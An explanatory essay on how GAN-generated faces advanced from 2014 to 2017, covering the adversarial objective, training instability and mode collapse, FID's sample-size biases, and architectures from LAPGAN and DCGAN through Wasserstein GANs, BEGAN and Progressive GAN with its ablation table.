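# How realistic GAN-generated faces became between 2014 and 2020, and what that says about the 2022 leap in AI images

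## What is a GAN, and what is claimed about its record on faces?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by working against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or from a collection of real photographs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and its generated faces were small grey patches. By 2020, GANs were producing million-pixel portraits that people often took for photographs. In 2022, a different kind of image generator became famous, which could draw more or less whatever a user described in a sentence. Most of these new systems were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

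The GAN record on faces is the usual evidence for the claim that photorealism, meaning how far a generated image passes for a photograph, rose smoothly for years before 2022. On this account, the 2022 leap was mainly in drawing any subject from a written prompt, while image quality improved much less. A strip of portraits shared in 2019 as "4.5 years of GAN progress" made the account familiar. This account bears on the dispute over whether AI will advance gradually or in a sudden takeoff.

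Either part of the claim could be wrong. The first part would be wrong if realism had stalled for years and one project had then gone far beyond what earlier results suggested, or if people could still easily pick out the GAN portraits of 2020. "Smoothly" is probably the word most likely to be wrong, since a few large steps can look like a smooth curve to someone who checks the record only once a year.

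The second part would be wrong if the systems of 2022 were much better than the best GANs at the subjects GANs handled best, such as close-up faces. If pictures of arbitrary scenes went from poor shortly before 2022 to nearly photographic afterwards, breadth and quality would have risen together, and it would be hard to attribute the leap to just one of them.

### The adversarial game

Generation starts from a latent code, which is a list of random numbers. The generator in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) turned a code of 512 numbers into a colour image of 1024×1024 pixels, which is a little over three million numbers. Initially, no number in the code stands for a nose or a hairline. The generator is a function with adjustable weights (23.1 million in this case), and training searches for weights that turn random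 codes into faces.

The discriminator takes an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that x is a real training image. Write z for a latent code and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from it. The game that Goodfellow and colleagues defined is then

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first E is an average over real images and the second an average over random codes. Both terms are at most zero. The first reaches zero when the discriminator gives every real image a 1, and the second when it gives every generated image a 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator affects only the second term.

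One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of latent codes and a batch of real images, and move the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that raises V.
2. Draw fresh codes, and move the generator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers V.
3. Repeat.

The second step is possible because both networks are differentiable. Differentiating a fake's score shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the score, and the chain rule then gives the corresponding changes to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a photograph. Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that everything the generator learns about the training data comes through the discriminator.

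For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images at x. If the two distributions are identical, D(x) is ½ everywhere and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the optimum of the game and that the generator reaches it only by matching the data distribution exactly. Their proof that training reaches this optimum assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that training updates p_g directly. Real training adjusts the weights of a finite network, so the proof does not apply to it.

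The generator's half of the formula also works poorly as it stands. Early in training, the fakes are bad and the discriminator confidently rejects them. Suppose it gives one fake a 0.01 probability of being real. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion into a probability, is then only 0.01 in magnitude, so the generator gets almost no signal just when it has most to learn. The 2014 paper therefore had the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which also pushes D higher for the fakes but has a slope of magnitude 0.99 at the same point. This is called the non-saturating loss, and practitioners adopted it because it works better, with no deeper theory behind the choice.

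### Sharp images, unstable training

Training a network to minimise pixel-by-pixel error encourages blurry images. Goodfellow's example is a model that predicts the next frame of a video of a moving head. The head could end up in several slightly different positions, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of them all, in which the ears practically vanish. A discriminator can easily reject that average because no training image looks like it. With a GAN loss added, the model produced one sharp frame.

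This intuition is good, but it doesn't fully explain why GANs make sharp samples. Many researchers at first credited the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of mismatch between distributions that the minimax game minimises. Goodfellow once shared that view but dropped it because GANs that minimised other divergences also made sharp samples. He wrote that the reason for the sharpness was "not entirely clear".

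Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, offered a more definite answer. They showed that with an optimal discriminator, the −log D update follows the gradient of KL(generated‖real) − 2·JSD, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and JSD the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The KL term in this direction heavily penalizes images that look fake but barely penalizes leaving out whole kinds of real image, which fits what GANs do. However, the derivation assumes that real and generated images both have smooth probability densities, and the same paper argues at length that they don't, so the result is suggestive at best.

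The argument about densities also explains much of the instability. A generator that takes 512 numbers as input can only produce images on a thin sheet, of at most 512 dimensions, inside a space of three million dimensions. Real photographs probably lie on another thin sheet. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that two such sheets share at most a negligible set of points, unless they line up in a way that the slightest random disturbance would destroy. A discriminator can therefore separate real images from generated ones perfectly. Its output is flat around almost every image of either kind, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

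They checked this on a DCGAN, a convolutional design from 2015 that most GANs of the time drew on. They froze its generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and each time trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even after 25 passes, when the generator's samples looked remarkably good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps. Under the −log D loss, the gradient grew and became noisy, and updates based on it made the images worse. Goodfellow had advised letting the discriminator get as strong as it can and using a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish, but this evidence suggests that doing so replaces vanishing gradients with noisy ones.

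Higher resolution makes GANs harder to train. Karras and colleagues note that generated images are easier to tell apart from real ones when they are larger, which amplifies the gradient problem. Larger images also use more memory, which forces smaller training batches. A rise in resolution is therefore evidence that training improved.

Even with useful gradients, the two networks may never settle. Goodfellow gives a simple game in which one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both follow their gradients continuously, they circle that point forever at a constant distance.

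The most common harmful form of this failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different latent codes to the same or nearly the same image. The 2014 paper already warned of it, under the name "the Helvetica scenario". Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common and might show up as a batch of pictures with one colour scheme, or as several views of a single dog. One explanation is that the generator adapts fully to a fixed discriminator before the discriminator is updated. The generator then does best by mapping every code to the one image that the discriminator rates as most likely real. The discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another, and the cycle repeats. Alternating small updates to the two networks is meant to prevent this, but doesn't guarantee it.

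Mode collapse matters for judging the record on faces because a badly collapsed generator may still produce a portrait that looks flawless. One realistic face therefore doesn't show that the generator can produce a variety of them.

### Conditioning and domain

A basic GAN is unconditional, meaning that the user draws a random code and gets a random face. Class conditioning adds a category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "church", and text conditioning adds a written description. Conditioning gives the user control and tends to improve the pictures. According to Goodfellow, using labels in any form almost always makes samples look dramatically better, though he could not say why. He advised comparing models that use labels only with others that do. Comparing an unconditional face GAN with a text-conditioned generator from 2022 goes against that advice.

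Image collections also differ in how wide a range of subjects they cover. A narrow domain contains one kind of thing, such as bedrooms, or faces cropped so that the eyes always fall in about the same place. An open domain covers any subject or scene. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories, lies in between. In 2016, the quality of GAN images depended largely on this range. DCGANs made good images of bedrooms, but GANs trained on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, even with labels, produced images that were only occasionally recognisable. Goodfellow's examples include animals with the wrong number of body parts and a cow that stands on two legs and four at once.

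*Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) described a GAN that generated images from written captions, and the samples from it that Goodfellow reproduces are birds and flowers. Steering by text was therefore not new in 2022. If the second part of the claim is right, the novelty was steering by text across an open domain. Because covering a broader domain had reduced image quality so much, an open-domain picture that looks as good as a narrow-domain one is itself an advance in quality, and the claim has to allow for that.

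### The image collections

Five collections of photographs recur in the record.

| Collection | Date | Contents | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Face Database | in use by 2012 | about 100,000 unlabelled grey faces, plus 4,000 labelled by expression | 48×48 |
| CelebA | 2014 | 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities | originals from 43×55 to 6732×8984 |
| LSUN | 2015 | 10 million images in 10 scene categories, 59 million in 20 object categories | shorter side above 256 |
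| CelebA-HQ | 2017 | 30,000 images selected from CelebA and processed | 1024×1024 |
| FFHQ | 2018 | 70,000 faces from Flickr | 1024×1024 |

Sources differ on the number and size of the images in the Toronto set. The figures above come from *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012). *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) puts the total at about 120,000, and *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?* (2015) gives the size as 96×96. The images are tiny by any of these figures. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, and the CelebA counts come from *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018).

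Some of the fine detail in CelebA-HQ's "real" faces was generated by a neural network rather than captured by a camera. To make the dataset, Karras and colleagues ran every CelebA image through one network that removes compression artefacts and another, itself trained adversarially, that enlarges pictures fourfold. They then cropped and resized the results, ranked them by an automatic measure of sharpness, and kept the top 30,000. A generator that matches CelebA-HQ perfectly has therefore matched something slightly different from photographs.

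Nvidia introduced the FFHQ face dataset with StyleGAN, its 2018 face generator. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes FFHQ as far more varied than CelebA-HQ in age, ethnicity and background, with many more hats and glasses. That variety presumably makes it the harder test, though it is still a narrow domain because the photos are aligned and cropped.

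LSUN is the main source for subjects other than faces. To build it, Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) had people label small samples and used classifiers to label the rest. Checks on 11 of the object categories found about 90% of the labels correct. Toys and computer renderings were among the main errors, so a generator trained on LSUN has learned from those too.

### Scoring with the Fréchet inception distance

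The usual automated score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed. It compares two groups of images and gives no verdict on any single picture. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and comes out as 2,048 numbers that summarise its visual features. The method takes the mean μr and covariance matrix Σr of these numbers over the real images, and the corresponding μg and Σg over the generated ones, usually 50,000 of them. It then treats each group as a Gaussian cloud and computes

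FID = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and two clouds with the same mean and covariance score zero.

Consider an example with one feature instead of 2,048. If that feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 across the generated ones, the variances are 1 and 4. The first term is (0 − 1)² = 1, and the second is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. The score is 2, half from the difference in means and half from the difference in spread.

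The second term raises the FID when a generator has mode collapse. A generator whose every image sits exactly at the real mean has no spread, and it scores 0 + (1 + 0 − 0) = 1. A generator with the correct spread and a mean of 1 also scores 1, so it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether a generator's images are all the same or varied but slightly off.

To test the FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged CelebA photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and in another test replaced some of them with ImageNet pictures. The score rose steadily with the amount of damage each time. This is good evidence that the FID detects large faults, but weaker evidence that it detects the small ones that show a nearly perfect face to be fake.

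Two FID scores are comparable only if they use the same dataset, resolution and number of images. The number matters because small samples inflate the score. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared real 32×32 images from CIFAR-10 with other real images from the same set and got about 8.1 with 10,000 samples, when the score should be near zero. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that FID on FFHQ fell from 11.65 to 5.30 when the sample grew from 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images to 50,000 of each. Switching to a different software library's copy of Inception-v3 lowered the 5.30 to 3.69. The method of resizing images can also change scores greatly, according to work by Parmar and colleagues summarised in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021).

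Matching the sample counts does not fully fix the problem. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the size of the inflation depends on the generator, so one model can beat another only because its scores are less inflated. The paper concluded that all comparisons by FID as then computed were unreliable, and proposed extrapolating to an infinite sample. The conclusion seems too strong for a large gap between two models under one protocol, but it is a fair warning about gaps of a point or so. The problem has outlasted GANs. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still treats the FID as a standard tool and its finite-sample bias as a known defect.

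Faults in the fine grain of skin or hair may also barely affect the score for portraits. Inception-v3 takes images of 299×299 pixels, so a 1024×1024 face has to be shrunk to about a twelfth of its pixels before scoring, which can remove those faults.

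## How did generated faces go from small grey patches to megapixel portraits by 2017?

Between June 2014 and October 2017, the largest generated faces grew from about 48×48 grey pixels to 1024×1024 colour pixels, so a generator had to produce roughly 1,400 times as many numbers per picture. Researchers spent much of that time making training stable, and several of the most important papers contain no faces.

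### Fully connected networks and image pyramids

The June 2014 generator was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. This design has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so the network has to learn this separately for each position. Goodfellow and colleagues trained it on the Toronto Face Database, probably at the dataset's usual 48×48 pixels.

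In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues showed random samples instead of their best ones, and put the closest training images beside them to check that the network hadn't simply memorised faces. They believed the samples were at least competitive with those of the better existing methods, but did not claim they were better.

To estimate how well the GAN fitted real faces, the team placed a small Gaussian bump on every generated sample and computed how probable unseen real faces were under the sum of the bumps. The GAN scored 2,057 (standard error 26), and an older method, a stack of contractive autoencoders, scored 2,110 (standard error 50). The gap is about as large as its uncertainty. The team also warned that this kind of estimate works badly for data with many dimensions, such as images.

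Radford, Metz and Chintala called the images from the 2014 method "noisy and incomprehensible" in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015).

One remedy was to split a large picture into easier pieces, as Denton, Chintala and colleagues did in June 2015 with LAPGAN, a system described in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*. A Laplacian pyramid stores an image as one tiny copy plus several layers of detail. Shrinking a 64×64 picture to 32×32 and enlarging it again blurs it, and the difference between the original and the blurred version is the detail at that level. Repeating this with the 32×32 copy gives the next level, and so on down to about 8×8.

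LAPGAN has a separate GAN for each level and builds a picture as follows:

1. The first generator turns random numbers into an 8×8 image.
2. The system enlarges this image to 16×16, which leaves it blurred.
3. A second generator takes the blurred image and some fresh random numbers, and outputs the missing detail. The system adds the detail to the blurred image.
4. Further generators do the same at 32×32 and 64×64.

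With u for enlargement and k for the level, counted from the finest, each step computes I_k = u(I_{k+1}) + G_k(z_k, u(I_{k+1})).

LAPGAN runs several GANs in a chain, which makes each one's job easier, but no discriminator ever compares a finished picture with a real one. Denton and colleagues acknowledged that they had given up any "global" notion of fidelity. Radford and colleagues thought LAPGAN's objects looked wobbly and blamed the noise that builds up along the chain. Each of LAPGAN's 64×64 scenes also started from a real photograph shrunk to 4×4 pixels, which gave the model some help.

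LAPGAN generated scenes and small objects, not faces, but its paper includes an early test of whether people could tell GAN images from photographs. Fifteen volunteers made about 10,000 judgements of tiny images based on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten categories of object, after seeing each one for between a twentieth of a second and two seconds. They took about 40% of the class-conditioned LAPGAN's images for real, compared with at most 10% of those from the 2014 design and more than 90% of the real photographs. Images of about 32×32 pixels have very little detail to get wrong, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how convincing larger images would be. The comparison with the 2014 design is more informative, though the class labels given to LAPGAN may account for part of the gap.

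### DCGAN's recipe for convolutional networks

Radford and colleagues released DCGAN in November 2015. It returned to a single generator and a single discriminator, both convolutional. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image, so the network can use a pattern it learns in one place, such as the edge of an eyelid, everywhere else.

Before DCGAN, Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a convolutional generator and discriminator on CIFAR-10, and LAPGAN had used convolutional networks at most of its levels. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) credits DCGAN's use of convolutional networks with making training much more stable. But Radford and colleagues report that earlier attempts to scale up GANs with such networks had failed, and that they had trouble with the standard designs themselves. It seems more accurate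 to credit the particular design they found after trying many.

The recipe had five main parts:

- **Learned resizing.** Image classifiers usually shrink their feature maps by a fixed rule, such as keeping the largest value in each small block. DCGAN replaced such rules with convolutions that move in steps of more than one pixel, so that the discriminator learned how to shrink an image and the generator how to enlarge one.
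- **No fully connected hidden layers.** Averaging each feature over the whole image improved stability but slowed learning. The team instead connected the convolutional layers directly to the input of the generator and the output of the discriminator.
- **Batch normalization.** This rescales the input to each unit so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 across the training batch. It proved critical for getting deep generators to start learning, and it kept them from mapping every latent code to the same image. Using it in every layer made the samples oscillate, so the team left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.
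- **Different activation functions.** Most of the generator used rectified units, which output zero for any negative input. The discriminator used leaky ones, which pass on a fifth of a negative input, and this worked well at higher resolutions in particular.
- **Gentler optimisation.** The team cut the learning rate from the usual 0.001 to 0.0002 and a momentum setting from 0.9 to 0.5, because the usual values made training unstable.

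The bedroom version of the generator expanded 100 random numbers into a small grid of features, then enlarged the grid in four steps to a 64×64 image. The face version presumably produced images of the same size. For training data, the team searched the web for the names of 10,000 people, downloaded about three million pictures, and used a face detector to get about 350,000 usable crops. This set was more than three times the size of the Toronto collection, and its photographs were in colour and far less uniform.

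The faces also gave some evidence that the generator had done more than memorize pictures. Radford and colleagues averaged the latent codes of three faces that shared a visual trait, did the same for other traits, and then added and subtracted the averages. The resulting codes produced faces with the expected combination of traits, while the same arithmetic on pixels produced a noisy overlap of several heads. The researchers also computed a "turn" direction from the codes of faces looking left and right, and shifting other codes along it reliably rotated the faces they produced.

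DCGAN reduced the instability, but some filters still occasionally collapsed into a single oscillating pattern during longer training runs. The paper lists no faults specific to faces, though it notes repeated noise textures in the generated bedrooms, which suggest that the model had not fully fitted the data.

The next increase in face size came in June 2016 with *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, 2016), although the paper's aim was to generate matching pairs of images, such as one face with and without glasses, without any matching pairs to train on. Its system, CoGAN, trains two GANs side by side, one only on faces with the attribute and the other only on faces without it. The two generators share the weights of their early layers, which determine the broad content of the picture, but have different final layers, which fill in the details. A single latent code then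 produces two pictures that appear to show the same person.

CoGAN's seven-layer convolutional networks, trained on CelebA, generated faces at 128×128 pixels, four times as many pixels as a 64×64 image. Liu and Tuzel did not measure how realistic the faces were, and their numerical tests of the method used handwritten digits. CoGAN therefore shows that a DCGAN-style network could generate 128×128 faces by mid-2016, but it is weak evidence of how good the best faces of that year could look.

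### What the Wasserstein loss fixed

DCGAN changed the networks but kept the original training objective, so a near-perfect discriminator still gave the generator no useful direction, the problem Arjovsky and Bottou had analysed. In *Wasserstein GAN* (January 2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed changing what the objective measures.

Their replacement is the earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein distance. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. In one of the paper's examples, the real data lie on a vertical line at x = 0, and the generator produces points on a parallel line at x = θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original game minimises, equals log 2 for every θ other than 0. Moving the generated line from θ = 5 to θ = 1 does not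 reduce it, so training gets no signal. The earth mover's distance is |θ|, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

Computing this distance directly for images is not feasible, but a theorem gives another form:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

where f ranges over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. A neural network can play the part of f. Arjovsky and colleagues called it a critic, because it gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability. The critic's weights move to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and the generator's weights move to narrow it. Without the limit on slope, the critic could make the gap as large as it liked. With the limit, it can't form a cliff between two flat regions, and the generator still gets a useful gradient when the critic is very good.

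To limit the slope, the team clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Arjovsky and colleagues called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it, but it worked well enough to test the idea. The critic's loss fell as the pictures improved, so researchers could use it to track progress during training. The team saw no mode collapse in any of their experiments.

These experiments used 64×64 images of bedrooms. With a DCGAN generator, both the old loss and the Wasserstein loss gave good pictures. When the team removed batch normalization and made the generator much smaller, the old loss failed, but the Wasserstein loss still produced recognisable samples. The Wasserstein loss mainly made training less sensitive to the choice of network, and there is little sign that it made pictures from a well-chosen network more realistic.

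Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced the clipping in April. They showed that clipping pushes most weights to one end or the other of the permitted range and leaves the critic with very simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients also grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, depending on the clipping threshold. Their alternative adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

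L = E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + 10 · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here D is the critic, and x̂ is a random point on a straight line between a real image and a generated one. The last term is zero when the critic's slope at such points is 1, and grows as the slope moves away from 1 in either direction. Checking the slope everywhere would be impossible, so the method checks it only along these lines, where in theory the best critic has a slope of 1.

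To test stability, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random variants of the DCGAN design and trained each on 32×32 ImageNet pictures, once with the original loss and once with their own. They judged success by the inception score, which uses a classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the images are. At a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the new loss, 42 with both losses, 11 with neither, and none with only the original. At a threshold of 7, just below the 7.24 that a standard DCGAN scored, 104 succeeded only with the new loss. The team chose the set of designs to demonstrate the method, so these counts don't apply to GANs in general, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

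The same paper reports that, for a given network design, its loss produced pictures about as good as those from the standard loss. It improved pictures indirectly, by making training stable enough for networks that would previously have failed, including one with 101 layers. The paper's largest samples were bedrooms at 128×128. The loss was first used to advance face generation six months later, when Progressive GAN adopted it.

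### Faces in the first half of 2017

*BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017), published by Google researchers in March, took a different approach to stability by using an autoencoder as the discriminator. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The discriminator learns to rebuild real faces accurately and generated ones badly, and the generator learns to make faces that the discriminator rebuilds well.

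Either the generator or the discriminator can easily overpower the other, so BEGAN adjusts the discriminator's loss during training to keep them balanced. It aims to hold the average rebuilding error on generated faces at a fixed fraction, γ, of the error on real ones. When the error on generated faces drops below that target, the loss gives more weight to rebuilding them badly, and when the error rises above the target, that weight falls. With γ at 0.3 the faces looked too much alike, while higher values made them more varied but added more visible faults.

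The best BEGAN faces were 128×128 pixels. The team trained on 360,000 celebrity photographs, with more varied head positions than the aligned faces in CelebA, and the largest model took about two and a half days to train on four Nvidia P100 processors. Berthelot and colleagues described their results as the first anatomically coherent images at high resolution, apart from some flowers and birds by another group. CoGAN had produced faces of the same size nine months earlier, so if that description is fair, BEGAN's advance was in how well the parts of a face fitted together.

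BEGAN's faults were mostly omissions. The team saw no glasses, few older people and more women than men among the samples. Profiles came out worse than frontal faces, probably because the training set had fewer of them. When the team searched for the latent code that best reproduced a photograph of a man with a cigarette, the cigarette was missing from the result. They also tried images of up to 256×256 pixels, which stayed coherent but lost sharpness.

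BEGAN's success with faces didn't carry over to more varied pictures. Its inception score on CIFAR-10 was 5.62, below the 6.16 that Gulrajani and colleagues list for DCGAN and the 7.86 they list for their own model. The inception score is a crude measure, but these results suggest that a method could produce better faces without producing better images in general.

The first megapixel GAN faces came from a small commercial project. In *Megapixel Size Image Creation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (June 2017), Marchesi adapted DCGAN to produce 1024×1024 pictures of women's faces. The goal was to create an image for a campaign about how British media misrepresent new mothers. Marchesi trained the model on about 1,800 pictures from magazines and social media, using a single Nvidia Titan X processor.

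Two changes, one to training and one to sampling, made this possible. Marchesi added a procedure that alternated the updates of the two networks every 50 steps, which kept their losses from diverging. After training, Marchesi drew the random inputs from a narrower range, such as −0.5 to 0.5 instead of −1 to 1, which removed many of the visible faults. This is an early, simple form of truncation, which means sampling only near the average latent code, and it reduces the variety of the faces.

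The achievement was smaller than the pixel count suggests. About 70% of the training pictures were smaller than 512×512, so the network learned mostly from enlarged images and had few examples of genuine fine detail. Marchesi shows only a couple of faces at full size, reports no score or human test, and doesn't check whether the generator had memorised its training pictures, which is a real risk with so few. Still, Marchesi showed that a DCGAN could output a face at this size without training failing, four months before Nvidia's much better known result. Karras and colleagues acknowledged the earlier work and described their own images as far more varied and of higher perceptual quality, which seems fair given the difference in data.

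### Growing the networks during training

Karras and colleagues at Nvidia published Progressive GAN in October 2017. Their main idea was to begin with tiny images and enlarge both networks during training. A 4×4 picture of a face contains little more than a patch of skin colour, some hair and a background, so a GAN can learn to produce such pictures quite reliably. The step to 8×8 is then small. The generator never has to learn to turn random numbers into a million pixels all at once.

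Training for the full-size portraits ran as follows:

1. Train a generator and a discriminator on faces shrunk to 4×4 pixels, until the discriminator has seen 800,000 real images.
2. Add a block of new layers to each network, so that both work at 8×8, and fade the blocks in gradually over the next 800,000 images.
3. Train the enlarged networks at 8×8 for another 800,000 images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each doubling, through 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 pixels to 1024.

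The fading prevents untrained layers from wrecking the trained ones. During a transition, the generator makes two versions of each picture. One is the output of the old layers, enlarged by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block, and the other comes from the new layers. The final picture is

(1 − α) × old version + α × new version

and α rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. At first the new layers have no effect, and by the end they produce the entire output. The discriminator blends its old and new inputs in the same way, and the real training images pass through a matching blend of the two resolutions. All the layers remain trainable throughout, so the coarse ones can still adjust after finer ones arrive.

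LAPGAN had also worked from coarse to fine, but with a separate GAN at every level. Progressive GAN uses a single GAN whose discriminator always evaluates the complete picture at the current resolution. This avoids the weakness that Denton and colleagues had accepted.

The distribution of weights in the finished generator suggests why starting at low resolution makes sense. About 21 million of its 23.1 million weights are in layers that work at 32×32 pixels or below. The last doubling, from 512×512 to 1024×1024, quadruples the number of pixels but adds only about 7,000 weights. Most of what the generator learns therefore concerns the arrangement of a face, and the final layers add fine texture.

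At 1024×1024, the processors had memory for only three images per batch, compared with 16 at 128×128 and below. Batch normalization relies on statistics from each batch, which are very noisy with only three images. Karras and colleagues dropped batch normalization, which DCGAN had needed, and introduced three simpler techniques.

The first, minibatch standard deviation, encourages variety. Near the end of the discriminator, it computes the standard deviation of each feature at each position across the batch, averages the results into a single number, and adds that number as an extra feature. If the generator makes nearly the same face every time, the number is close to zero for generated batches and larger for real ones, so the discriminator can detect the repetition. This pushes the generator to vary its faces. The technique adds no weights of its own.

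Equalized learning rate makes all the weights learn at a similar speed. The Adam optimiser takes steps of roughly the same size for every weight, however large the weight is. If each step is 0.001, a weight that has to change by 0.01 needs about ten steps, and one that has to change by 1 needs about a thousand. The usual ways of choosing initial weights give some layers larger weights than others, so the layers learn at different speeds. Progressive GAN starts every weight from the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiplies each layer's weights by a fixed constant whenever the network runs, so the optimiser works on numbers of similar size in every layer.

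Pixelwise normalization stops the signals in the generator from growing out of control. After each 3×3 convolution, it takes the list of N feature values a at one pixel and divides each of them by the root mean square of the list:

b_j = a_j / √((1/N) Σ a_i² + 0.00000001)

If a pixel has two features, with values 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54, and dividing each value by it gives about 0.85 and 1.13. Values of 300 and 400 give the same results, so the features keep their proportions but their overall size can't keep growing. Karras and colleagues had noticed that mode collapse tends to happen within about a dozen batches. It usually starts when the discriminator overshoots and sends exaggerated gradients to the generator, after which the signals in both networks grow. They were surprised that such a blunt constraint didn't seem to do any harm.

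The team mostly used the Wasserstein loss with the gradient penalty, but they also produced megapixel (1024×1024) faces with a least-squares loss. That version was less stable and needed added noise in the discriminator. The Wasserstein loss therefore made megapixel faces easier to produce, but the result did not depend entirely on it.

### What the ablation measured

An ablation adds or removes the parts of a method one at a time to find out what each contributes. Karras and colleagues ran theirs on CelebA faces at 128×128 pixels and scored it mainly with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which applies the earth mover's idea to small patches of images. The calculation has four steps:

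1. Take 16,384 images from each group, real and generated, and split each one into the levels of a Laplacian pyramid, from 16×16 up to full size.
2. Cut 128 patches of 7×7 pixels from every image at every level. With three colour channels, each patch is a list of 147 numbers. Normalise the colours.
3. Choose a random direction in this 147-dimensional space and reduce every patch to one number, its position along that direction. Sort the real and generated numbers separately, and average the differences between numbers of the same rank.
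4. Average the result over 512 random directions.

To illustrate the third step, suppose three real patches fall at 1, 2 and 6, and three generated ones at 2, 3 and 4. Pairing them in sorted order gives differences of 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is their average, about 1.33. No other pairing gives a smaller average. Lower distances are better. The coarse levels respond to large structures and the fine levels to sharp edges and noise.

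The table gives the distances multiplied by 1,000, as the paper does. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Configuration | Average of four levels | Finest level (128×128) | Coarsest level (16×16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Gulrajani and colleagues | 9.28 | 12.99 | 8.73 |
| Progressive growing | 4.28 | 4.62 | 6.06 |
| Batch cut from 64 images to 16 | 46.23 | 75.42 | 26.57 |
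| Revised settings, no batch or layer normalization | 8.07 | 9.20 | 11.84 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 7.04 | 13.94 | 5.71 |
| Equalized learning rate | 4.39 | 4.42 | 7.52 |
| Pixelwise normalization | 3.56 | 4.06 | 5.13 |
| Larger network, longer training | 2.96 | 2.42 | 4.99 |

Progressive growing alone cut the average distance by more than half, from 9.28 to 4.28. The distance fell by 64% in fine detail and by 31% at the coarsest level. This fits the idea that growing lets the later layers mainly add detail, because the coarse structure is already in place when they are added.

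The remaining techniques contributed less than the row-by-row changes suggest. Cutting the batch from 64 to 16 images made the results much worse, and most of the later rows recover that loss. The net improvement from the second row to the seventh is only from 4.28 to 3.56. At 128×128, a team could have kept the larger batch and done nearly as well without these techniques. They were probably essential at 1024×1024, where the larger batch was not an option, though the ablation did not test that size.

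The final drop to 2.96 isn't a like-for-like comparison, because for all the rows above it the team deliberately used a smaller network and stopped training after 10 million images, to make the differences between methods easier to see. The fair comparison for the complete method is 9.28 against 3.56. The table also gives only one value per configuration, with no spread between repeated runs, so it's hard to know how much a small change means. Minibatch standard deviation, for example, improved the average from 8.07 to 7.04 but made the finest level worse. An older and more complicated technique for increasing variety, tested in its place, worsened the average to 9.84.

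This measure is limited too, because it records which patches occur in the images but not where. A misplaced ear with convincing skin might barely affect the score. At the 16×16 level, a patch covers almost half the width of the picture, so the measure captures some of the layout. It still matched visible quality better than MS-SSIM, an alternative the team tried, which measures how similar generated images are to one another. MS-SSIM barely changed between the baseline (0.285) and the final model (0.283), although the final faces looked much better.

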